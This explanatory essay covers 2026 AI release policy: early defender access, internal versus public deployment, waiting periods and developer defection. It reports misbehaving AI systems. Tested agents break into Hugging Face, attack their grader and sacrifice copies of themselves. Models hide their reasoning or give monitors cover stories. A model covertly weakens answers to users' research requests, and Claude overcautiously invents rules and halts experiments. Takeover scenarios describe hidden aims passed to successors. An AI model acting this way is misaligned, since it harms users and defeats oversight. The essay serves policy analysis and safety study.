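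The complaint about patches still looked justified months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's records when the program was almost five months old. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only about a tenth had reached maintainers. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Its dashboard gave a higher number of patches, 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. By either count, maintainers had not fixed most of what Anthropic had reported to them. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his figures come from Anthropic's records.

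Commey's formula shows how much this difference in speed matters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days after it announced the partner program. If attackers take just over a year to find a substitute, as in his baseline, an organization that needs two months on average to protect itself would have about a 60% chance of a head start during those 63 days, while one that needs two years would have about an 8% chance. The real window was probably somewhat longer, because some partners had the model several weeks before the announcement and Fable 5's safeguards limit what attackers can do with it.

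### Did early access reduce attacks?

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the 12 launch partners and IBM with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they would have if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend, or about 36 more per firm each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

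The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because they disclosed more flaws. For example, if a firm goes from disclosing 100 flaws to disclosing 250, and attackers exploit two in each case, the share falls from 2% to 0.8%. Mosk's evidence therefore supports the claim that finding and publishing more flaws didn't help attackers, but it is weaker evidence that early access reduced attacks. Fixing the extra flaws may still prevent attacks later, when more attackers have strong models.

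Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. He could see when a firm issued a fix, but not when users installed it, and a fix protects users only once it is installed.

### Who is missing from the first group?

All 12 launch partners are based in the United States. They are sensible choices if the aim is to protect many people quickly, because other organizations depend on their operating systems, browsers and cloud services. By June, Anthropic had added roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, but it still excluded firms controlled from China or Russia. People outside those countries also use Chinese products, so unfixed flaws in those products put them at risk too.

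Independent researchers did not get access either, although individuals found just over half of the publicly recorded flaws in Mosk's data. Those who had specialized in the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This side effect usefully moved human effort to code that Mythos Preview wasn't checking, but the researchers had to do that work with weaker models.

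A larger first group protects more software but also has more people who could leak the model or misuse it. Neither Landolt and colleagues nor Commey can say how large the group should be. Landolt and colleagues assume a single defender who never leaks anything, and Commey accounts for the group's reach but not for leaks from its members.

### What would decide between the two models?

The models lead to different advice mainly because they make different assumptions about attackers and about what happens after the window.

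| | Landolt and colleagues | Commey |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers during the window | Have only the previous generation | May find a substitute at any time |
| Defenders | One, which always gets the new model first | A selected group and a wider population |
| How protection works | Find, patch, test, ship, then wait for users | One deployment step |
| Can attackers learn from patches? | Yes | No |
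| Open weights as an alternative | Not considered | Two versions |
| Source of the main inputs | Language-model panel and a chosen delay cost | Illustrative values |

The most useful measurement would be how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute for the new model. If they usually need longer than the window, Landolt and colleagues' assumption is a fair approximation, but if they need only weeks, the selected defenders will rarely finish first. Investigators could look for the earliest attacks that required the new model's abilities, and testers could record when an open-weight model first matches the new model on the same tasks. Both methods would miss a model that attackers stole secretly and used carefully.

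Developers could measure the defenders' speed much more easily. For each recipient, they could record when it got access, when it shipped its patches and when most users had installed them. They should keep separate figures for large companies and volunteer projects, since an average would hide the difference between Mozilla and a project with one maintainer.

To compare an early-access window with releasing open weights, researchers would also need to know how much harm opportunistic attackers do with a freely available model, and how much protection is added by defenders who would otherwise lack access. Download counts would not measure that protection, because defenders can download a model and never use it to fix anything. A record of how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work would show whether cases like Hugging Face's are common.

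Commey suggests tying the length of a window to results, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source software, and reviewing it if someone publishes a comparable model. This makes more sense than choosing 168 days in advance. But if the window stays open until the recipients have finished, they have less reason to hurry, while their competitors and the public keep waiting. Setting a maximum length would reduce that problem, as the 90-day deadline does for ordinary flaws.

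## Should a company use a new model before the public can?

A company that has trained a new model can use it to build the next one while the public waits for access. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *Beware delaying public deployment* in mid-2026, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos and the US government was restricting GPT-5.6. The essay warns that such delays may do harm unless the company also slows its development and internal deployment.

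### The model that shapes its successor

The essay is mainly about takeovers, in which an AI with aims nobody intended, or a few people who control an AI, seize power over everyone else. It simplifies the path to a takeover into two steps that repeat:

1. A company deploys an AI internally. The AI does AI research by itself and helps to build a more capable one, AI++.
2. The company releases AI++ to the public. If AI++ wants to take over and is able to, it does. If not, the company puts AI++ to work internally, and the cycle starts again.

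The AI in the first step shapes AI++'s goals, so testing AI++ carefully and holding it back may not prevent the disaster in the second step. Suppose Alder's level 6 model has a hidden aim, and Alder lets it design the training for level 7. Level 6 can pass on its aim, along with the knowledge of how to get through Alder's tests. Alder then keeps level 7 from the public for six months as a precaution, but level 7 still has the aim and spends those months building level 8.

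The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's own fictional scenario. In the story, an AI called Agent-4 automates all AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a superintelligence with the wrong goals. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 wipes out humanity in 2030, long after people have lost the chance to intervene. The story makes the argument easier to follow, but it isn't evidence that events would go this way.

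A company could, in theory, refuse to ever release an AI that is able to take over. According to the essay, an AI would have to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release, but this policy would probably still fail. The AI might seem safe in every test, or outmaneuver the people who want to keep it inside the company. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful. Even if the company didn't release it, the AI might escape, or somebody might steal its weights.

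How soon the argument applies depends on how much of the research the AI does. If engineers design the training and check what the AI writes, a hidden aim has less chance to spread. Amodei said in November that no AI could yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding, but that one might in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The AI Futures essay tentatively says Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, though it doesn't claim the model was dangerous enough to cause a global catastrophe.

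For models like Mythos, the essay's case rests more on what people lose when the gap is wide. Society has less time to understand and react to what AI can do, and fewer people have the best AI. Outsiders also can't use it to work out what is true, negotiate with each other or do safety research. For models that can almost automate AI research, the essay suggests that companies reverse the usual order and release each model publicly before using it in that research.

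The essay also warns that a company could avoid some legal burdens by releasing less and using the same models internally. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model. Liability for serious harm could also discourage release, since a model that only its developer uses rarely harms anyone directly. The concern is reasonable, but SB 53 doesn't apply only to releases, because it also requires the confidential summaries of internal risks that Kwon and Casper describe. The essay expresses little confidence that such laws do more harm than good.

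### Who knows what the company has?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made a related case in 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to automate research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and the government shutting the project down. He thinks they would probably tell the White House, since a president who already knows about the project is more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to investigate.

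A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thinks that once an AI is more capable than people and has access to everything, a single fault could be catastrophic if it leads the AI to stop people from noticing and fixing it. If the AI turned out to be loyal, those few people would have unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might misuse it, for instance to avoid a trial over their earlier reckless decisions.

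Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research warn of the same two outcomes in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company might lose control of an AI it uses for AI research, or it might gain power without outsiders noticing. The second outcome would undermine the balance of power between companies and governments, because officials cannot respond to a lead they don't know about. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research has since called for reports to the government on the share of AI development that companies have automated.

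Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for much the same reason as Bostrom, who thought it would make the race closer and reward whoever cut corners. Kokotajlo now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

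He proposes that once AI reaches a certain level, companies should:

- publish how well their best internal models do on tests of capability
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally
- publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public, and keep it up to date
- let employees criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission

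He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. Some bad actors would learn things sooner. He accepts this downside but thinks company leaders tend to exaggerate it.

People can know what a model does, and experts can study it, without a public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this may not be enough, because public use shows more of what a model can do and makes far more people aware of it. Experts and the public would probably find different problems. Ten thousand researchers with good tools are more likely to find a hidden aim than millions of people using the model for everyday tasks, but public use would show much sooner how the model affects schools and jobs.

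So far companies have been less secretive than Kokotajlo expected. He guessed that developers typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it, although the capability may have existed somewhat earlier. In November Mills reported on models that the companies had not released, but she did not say how much of the companies' research those models were doing, which matters most for this argument.

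### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that an AI model, unlike a car, can harm the public before anyone outside the company can use it. Thieves may steal the weights, and employees may misuse the model, perhaps a version without safeguards. The model may also pursue aims of its own by sabotaging research, copying itself to other computers or persuading people to help it. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before they have a product.

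A company can end the dangers of internal use by stopping it, and the same is true of public access. But METR points out that stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. A company that keeps a model internal "to be safe" must therefore still guard the weights, and a test just before release comes too late to address the risk of theft before then.

METR recommends testing models before widespread internal use, forecasting their capabilities before training, and securing the weights. It also asks companies to monitor internal use and to tell the public how they make these decisions. It does not recommend earlier public release, and it notes that keeping a model secret provides some protection. METR therefore agrees with the AI Futures Project about when the danger begins, but it does not show that public access would reduce that danger.

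Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, METR also found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

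Paul Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, he argues, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Amodei warned in September that more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

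The incident strongly supports METR's argument. No customer was involved, and OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. The incident is weaker evidence about the gap between internal and public use, because OpenAI was testing these agents, not using them to build a successor, and releasing them earlier would not have made the test more secure. Someone who favors delay could even cite the incident as a reason not to give such a model to millions of people.

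The most direct response to the incident would be better containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different protections for each stage. The company says it isolates models during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal deployment, and guards against large-scale misuse once customers have them.

### Why the public might have to wait

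The best-known reason for delay is the risk of misuse. A public release gives the model to people nobody has checked, and determined users often find ways around its safeguards. If one of them used it to make a dangerous pathogen, withdrawing the model afterwards would not help. Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* reports that even David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought models like Mythos could not be released to the public as soon as they were ready. Ball had criticized senior officials in the same administration for underrating catastrophic risks from AI.

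*Beware delaying public deployment* takes this objection seriously and accepts that delaying the first models that could enable a catastrophe would probably reduce the risk in the short term. It also describes a strategy that critics of early release could adopt, in which companies delay every release long enough that the public never has the best AI and defenders always have better AI than attackers. The essay concedes that this might be the best protection against misuse for some years.

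Delaying public release is hard to sustain. If defenders always get models a year before the public, and a rival then releases its best model or someone leaks one, attackers gain a year of progress in a day with a model unlike anything most of society has dealt with. Holding back every model would also cost companies a great deal of revenue. The essay concludes that delay helps against misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably, though not conclusively, harmful in the long run.

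The answer may also differ by type of misuse. According to the essay, attackers have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but refusing dangerous requests harms defenders less in biology. Doctors rarely need instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, while security engineers need working attacks for their tests. A company could therefore release a model with strict limits on biology fairly early, and give defenders access before the public mainly to guard against hacking.

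Another reason to wait is that a public model helps rivals catch up, through their own research or through distillation. The AI Futures essay suggests blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. This could work against a rival that asks the model to design a training run, but it would do much less against distillation, because a rival's model can learn a lot from answers to ordinary questions about law or mathematics.

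Internal use may also reveal faults before they reach the public. A company's staff know the system, can watch the model and can switch it off. If the model deletes the wrong files, it is better that this affects a few hundred engineers than a hundred million customers. Supporters of early release cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it is bad testing to expose everyone to a fault that ten people could have found.

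The essay agrees that internal use can help a company judge a model's alignment, but favors starting with work where less is at stake than in AI research. Staff could use the model to summarize meetings or fix the company's website, for example. If it misbehaved there, it would not have affected its successor's training. This removes much of the conflict between the two sides, because a company can learn from internal use without immediately giving the model the most dangerous job.

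Some of the insiders in Mills's report would go further and never release the strongest models. Outsiders would get only limited products for business, science and mathematics. Her sources said these models hide their reasoning or invent a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an account of her report, adds that researchers warn that testing and using these models internally is risky too.

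In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that this position is self-defeating. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer build a weapon, he says, they can't be trusted to catch it poisoning its successor's training data. He compares it to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. In his view, before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve all the problems it would have to solve for a public release, and others as well.

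Patel is right about models with bad aims of their own, but he overstates the overlap. A perfectly obedient model might help a terrorist who tricked it, yet still be fairly safe when used by a few hundred engineers who don't want to trick it. Better misuse classifiers would matter a lot for releasing such a model to the public, but rather little for using it in research. Anthropic said it paused releases in November because of its misuse classifiers, so the pause alone didn't prove that its models were unfit for internal work. But the employees who spoke to Mills described models that deceive their own monitors, and Patel's argument is strong for those models.

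### Waiting before building the next model

By December 2026, there were three main versions of a waiting period. Each limits recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better ones, which then do the same.

The shortest wait is the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company may lengthen it over time.

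In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a longer delay, required by law. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he suggests starting with perhaps 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend this substantially. During the delay, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to distinguish full self-improvement from what companies have done for years, such as using AI to write code that filters data.

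Patel would also require public access during the wait, so that no company could use a model to build its successor until people had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies would have time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos in its own AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

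He wants a rule because he expects the gap to grow without one. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers, set up secure servers with its cloud partners and train the model for tasks like making slide presentations, none of which its research needs. A release may also provoke the public and the government if each one threatens more jobs. And the company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

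To compare the rules, suppose Alder finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 45 days to test it and build safeguards for the public. The table shows the first day Alder may use the model to build its successor, depending on when Alder releases the model.

| Rule | Public release on day 45 | Public release on day 200 | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
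| Anthropic's 14 days | Day 14 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | Day 60 to 90 | Day 60 to 90 | Day 60 to 90 |
| Patel's 90 days in public use | Day 135 | Day 290 | Never |

Under Anthropic's rule, Alder could spend 31 days building the next model before the public got this one, even with the early release on day 45. Under Amodei's proposal, the public would get this model 15 to 45 days before that work began, but only because Alder chose to release it early. If Alder waited until day 200 under Amodei's proposal, the work would begin 110 to 140 days before the public got the model, and only Patel's rule gives Alder a reason to shorten that lead.

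Patel's rule would have made a large difference in 2026. Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview to build a successor until September 7, assuming that Fable 5, released on June 9, counts as its public version and that Fable 5's suspension doesn't affect the count of days. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 six days before that date. If the rule had existed, Anthropic would presumably have released something much sooner, which is the effect Patel intends.

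That pressure is also the rule's main weakness. Under Amodei's proposal, Alder can do its 45 days of testing during the waiting period and lose nothing. Under Patel's, each extra day of testing delays the next model by a day. A company in a close race would be tempted to test for only 20 days, and the public would bear the risk. Mandatory testing by a government agency or a licensed outsider, which Amodei proposes separately, would make it harder to cut testing short.

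The public version may also refuse to do frontier research, which would prevent the public from judging the ability that matters most, how well the model builds other models. People would still notice flattery or carelessness, and governments would have some time to respond. But a hidden aim might not show up in 90 days of ordinary use, particularly if the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of monitoring. Kokotajlo's outside researchers would have a better chance of finding it, so his proposal and Patel's would work better together than either would alone.

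All of these rules also depend on what counts as a new model. If Alder improves its model by 2% every week, no single update may be "significantly" more capable, but after ten weeks the model is about 22% better. A rule that exempts small improvements would then let Alder use each update internally with almost no wait. Small steps, which are supposed to make public release safer, could become a way around the limit on internal use.

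Lifland's forecasting model avoids this problem by assuming that the wait applies to every improvement, an assumption he calls generous. In the model, waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14 days applied throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. The second milestone is delayed more because each generation of models has to wait before it can help with the next.

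Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. A wait that binds only American companies shortens their lead, and under Patel's version Chinese developers could also train on the released model while its developer waited.

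OpenAI's proposal from the same week ties each capability threshold to safeguards rather than a fixed number of days. The first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). This fits the danger better than a fixed wait, because a model that people can understand may not need 90 days, and waiting longer doesn't make a model that deceives its monitors safer. But someone has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable with today's methods of assessing risk. A waiting period is cruder, but an inspector with access to the company's records could check whether the company had waited.

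## How could a leading developer defect?

A developer defects when it departs from the expected pattern of tested, successive releases to gain an advantage over others. Outsiders can often see the departure but rarely its purpose. Anthropic cited safety when it kept Mythos Preview from the public in the spring of 2026, but a company that only wanted to keep a powerful tool for itself could have withheld the model and given the same reason.

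A company's other conduct can help show whether it is withholding something because of the danger or to gain an advantage. If the reason is danger, the company should limit its own use wherever the same danger exists and lift the restriction once it has fixed the problem, whereas a company seeking an advantage will restrict only others. Many companies will have both motives, so this evidence may show which one matters more without ruling the other out.

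### Keeping the best model in-house

The simplest way to defect is to stop releasing models and use the best one for research. Suppose Alder does this with its level 7 model. It loses the income from selling level 7, but Birch can't buy access to the model or train on its answers. If level 7 makes Alder's researchers much faster, the growing lead may be worth more than the lost sales.

Outsiders would see little of this. They might notice that Alder keeps buying computing power while its public models barely improve, or that its staff publish results no public model could have produced.

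Alder may also have stopped because level 7 keeps breaking out of its test environment. In that case, we would expect it to restrict its own staff's use of the model and slow down work on level 8. Anthropic did both in November 2026, which makes its safety explanation more believable. A company that worries only about misuse by outsiders has less reason to limit its staff's use of the model, so its spending on the safeguards that would let it release the model is a better sign of whether its explanation is true.

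The most useful evidence would be records of how much computing power the withheld model uses for research before and after releases stop. If that amount triples during a pause, the company is gaining from the pause, even if it paused for a good reason.

### Selling a model without its research skills

A company can also release every model on time but withhold only the abilities that would help others build AI. It keeps its income, and customers can study almost everything the model does, but rivals don't get the research help that would let them catch up. Outsiders can detect this by testing the public model on research tasks, provided they know how well the internal version does on the same tasks.

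Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5 in this way when it released the model on June 9, 2026. The company had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests for frontier model development, according to the original wording quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). The measures covered pretraining software, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. Fable answered these requests less well without telling users, whereas it openly passed requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model.

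Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's parameters, or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The company estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the reason as concern about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic added that it was unsure how severe this risk was, and that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company explaining that it hid the measures because users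 can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so these take longer to get right. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and block fewer innocent requests.

The reaction was hostile, even among people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball as saying the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Critics also feared that the limits would hinder academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within two days Anthropic apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and said Fable would now visibly hand such requests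 to an Opus model.

Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He claimed that the frontier then wouldn't advance "by definition" (Fortune, 2026). That isn't quite right, since the second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one. The ban would then pass to that company, so the leaders would stay close together.

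Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still lists distributed training systems, AI chip design, and writing low-level code for some unusual chips among the blocked tasks. Anthropic went further with Fable 5.2, released in November, by holding back some research skills during training. Fable 5.2 is only about as good as the weaker Opus 5.5 at improving the design of language models and speeding up the code that runs on AI chips, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail*. The same limits apply to Mythos 5.2, so even vetted customers don't get these skills.

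Later that month, Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who also works for Anthropic as a contractor, accused Claude of sabotaging AI research. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to do so. He blamed overcaution, in which Claude invents rules during a long task and follows them too strictly. Anthropic had also seen this in Opus 5.5, which didn't have the latest training changes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research. A user who gets no experiment can't easily tell whether the cause is a deliberate limit, overcaution or an ordinary failure. After the hidden measures of June, some users were ready to suspect a deliberate limit.

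Anthropic's stated aim is to avoid speeding up other developers, which also protects its own lead, so safety and competition are hard to separate here. But its stated concern is about developers with weak safeguards, and a company acting only on that concern would let careful rivals and university laboratories qualify for the full model, much as vetted defenders qualify for Mythos. It would also matter whether Anthropic's own researchers use the limited version. In June they had used Mythos 5 extensively before release, and the company reported that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not doubled the pace of its progress. This suggests that the restriction gave Anthropic only a modest advantage at the time, and that the danger it was meant to prevent was also modest.

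### Cutting off a rival

A developer that sells access to its model can refuse to sell to a particular company. That company may lose a tool for its own engineers and customers who wanted the model. Outsiders usually notice quickly, because users lose a service.

Cursor is a coding program that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. It completed the purchase in August (Shah and Kalia, Reuters). SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026).

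On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes November 12 as the shutoff date and rules out giving Cursor future models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought the company, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also felt more accountable for how customers used its next model, Astra. It could cancel Cursor's contract only within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided.

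IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the withdrawal as a commercial move that strengthens OpenAI's own coding product, Codex, and makes access to a model "a competitive instrument". But IDC also notes that programmers can keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so OpenAI did not cut off access completely.

Both explanations fit the timing, because the purchase gave Cursor an owner that OpenAI both competed with and distrusted. OpenAI's treatment of other customers would be better evidence. Its stated reason becomes more convincing if it also cuts off companies that break its terms but don't compete with it, and keeps supplying rivals that follow its terms. It would also help to know whether SpaceX could have kept access by accepting audits or closer monitoring.

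A leading developer's decision to exclude a rival affects the balance of power even when it is justified. If the leader can exclude whichever rival is catching up, public release protects customers' access much better than it protects competition.

### Releasing too early

A developer can also gain by testing less and releasing sooner. It may win customers who don't want to switch later and programmers who build products around its model. Outsiders might notice that testers got days instead of weeks, or that faults appeared soon after launch. There can be a safety reason to release quickly, such as when defenders urgently need the model. In that case, the company should be willing to publish its test results, say which tests it skipped, and release the model to defenders first. If it moves its launch up to the day before a rival's, safety is a less likely explanation.

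In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this temptation as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

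A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and when e = 1, a team minds losing as much as a disaster.

The table applies the model to two teams with e = 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2. Safety is capped at 1, even where a formula gives a higher value.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Winner's average safety in the example | Chance of disaster |
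|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | Highest possible capability ÷ 2e | 1.00 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Own capability ÷ (1 + e) | 0.67 | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Lead over the other team ÷ e | 0.58 | 42% |

In the first row, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But it wins safely only 49% of the time, so it does better by staying careful. In the last row, each team knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, it can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below 0.1. Above that, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety. Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger, because teams that know they are nearly level take the greatest risks.

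More information doesn't always increase the risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. When no team knows any capability, even its own, there is again no risk.

The result counts against incremental release, since rivals learn from every release how strong a developer is. It also counts against Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish the test scores of their internal models. However, the model behind this result has only one race, with one winner, and the teams can't make agreements. Companies that release many AI models over several years can use the same information to check whether a rival is keeping a promise to wait. They may also learn from early releases how to be safe without slowing down as much, which the model doesn't allow for.

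Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, examines when companies release rather than how much safety they choose. Two firms start developing at the same time. Their models get better and less harmful the longer they wait, with diminishing returns. In Qi's main example, the first to release gets 70% of the market, and firms that release together get half each. A firm that releases at time t earns

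e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) × market share.

The first factor makes later profits worth less, and the second is the model's quality.

A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40. The best time for society is slightly later, at 2.64, because a firm ignores part of the harm that its model does to others. If two firms both planned to release at 2.40 and share the market, each would earn about 0.36, but either could earn 0.50 by releasing just before the other. Each therefore keeps moving its release earlier than the other's until time 0.38, when going first earns no more than waiting and taking the remaining 30% of the market. The model's quality is then only 32% of its maximum, compared with 93% at the best time for society. In this example, firms release too early mainly because they compete, and only slightly because they ignore some of the harm to others.

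In Qi's model, a firm that shares the market at 0.38 earns about 0.15, while one that lets its rival go first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21. The model should therefore produce one rushed release and one much later release, but Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38. This matters because Qi cites the launches by four developers between November 12 and 24, 2025, as confirmation that rivals release together. Qi describes the paper, a preprint, as preliminary.

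Two of its other results are that limited releases get shorter as the advantage of being first grows, and that the first release comes earlier when there are more firms. Limited releases get shorter because the company loses more of the market with each week it serves only a few selected customers. So close competition, which is supposed to stop any one company from getting too far ahead, can also reduce testing.

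Qi assumes that better models do less harm and that a firm earns nothing from a model before releasing it. Neither assumption fits the strongest models of 2026 very well. Developers delayed releasing some of them because of what they could do, and used them in-house in the meantime. A company is tempted to release too early if it mainly wants customers, and late or never if it mainly wants to speed up its research.

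### Dropping a pledge

While its models are weak, a company gives up little by promising to stop if AI becomes too dangerous, and the promise can win the trust of employees, customers and governments. Once a model gets close to the point where the company would have to stop, the company can gain by changing the promise. Outsiders can see the change if the promise was public, though they may not know how close the company's unreleased models were to that point.

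In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The earlier text, as quoted by Qi, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

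Qi treats this as direct confirmation that competition breaks voluntary promises, and it is consistent with that claim. But Kaplan's reason is also a real argument about safety, since a pause could leave less careful companies in front. The weakness in his argument is that Anthropic already had strong competitors when it adopted the policy in 2023, so it could have promised from the start to stop only if rivals did too.

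Such a change is easier to judge if we know whether the company's unreleased models were about to trigger the old rule, and whether outsiders can check anything in the new one. The November delays make it less likely that Anthropic changed the policy simply to avoid ever slowing down. But rivals and governments can plan around a promise more easily than around a pause that depends on the company's judgment at the time.

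### When does defection pay?

A repeated game can show why a company might keep to the steps for years and then abandon them. Suppose a company earns 3 units in each period when everyone keeps to the steps. If it defects, it earns 5 in that period, but its rivals notice and stop cooperating for good, so it earns 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the company values each period's earnings at 90% of the same earnings one period earlier.

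Keeping to the steps forever is worth

3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

Defecting now is worth

5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 5 + 9 = 14.

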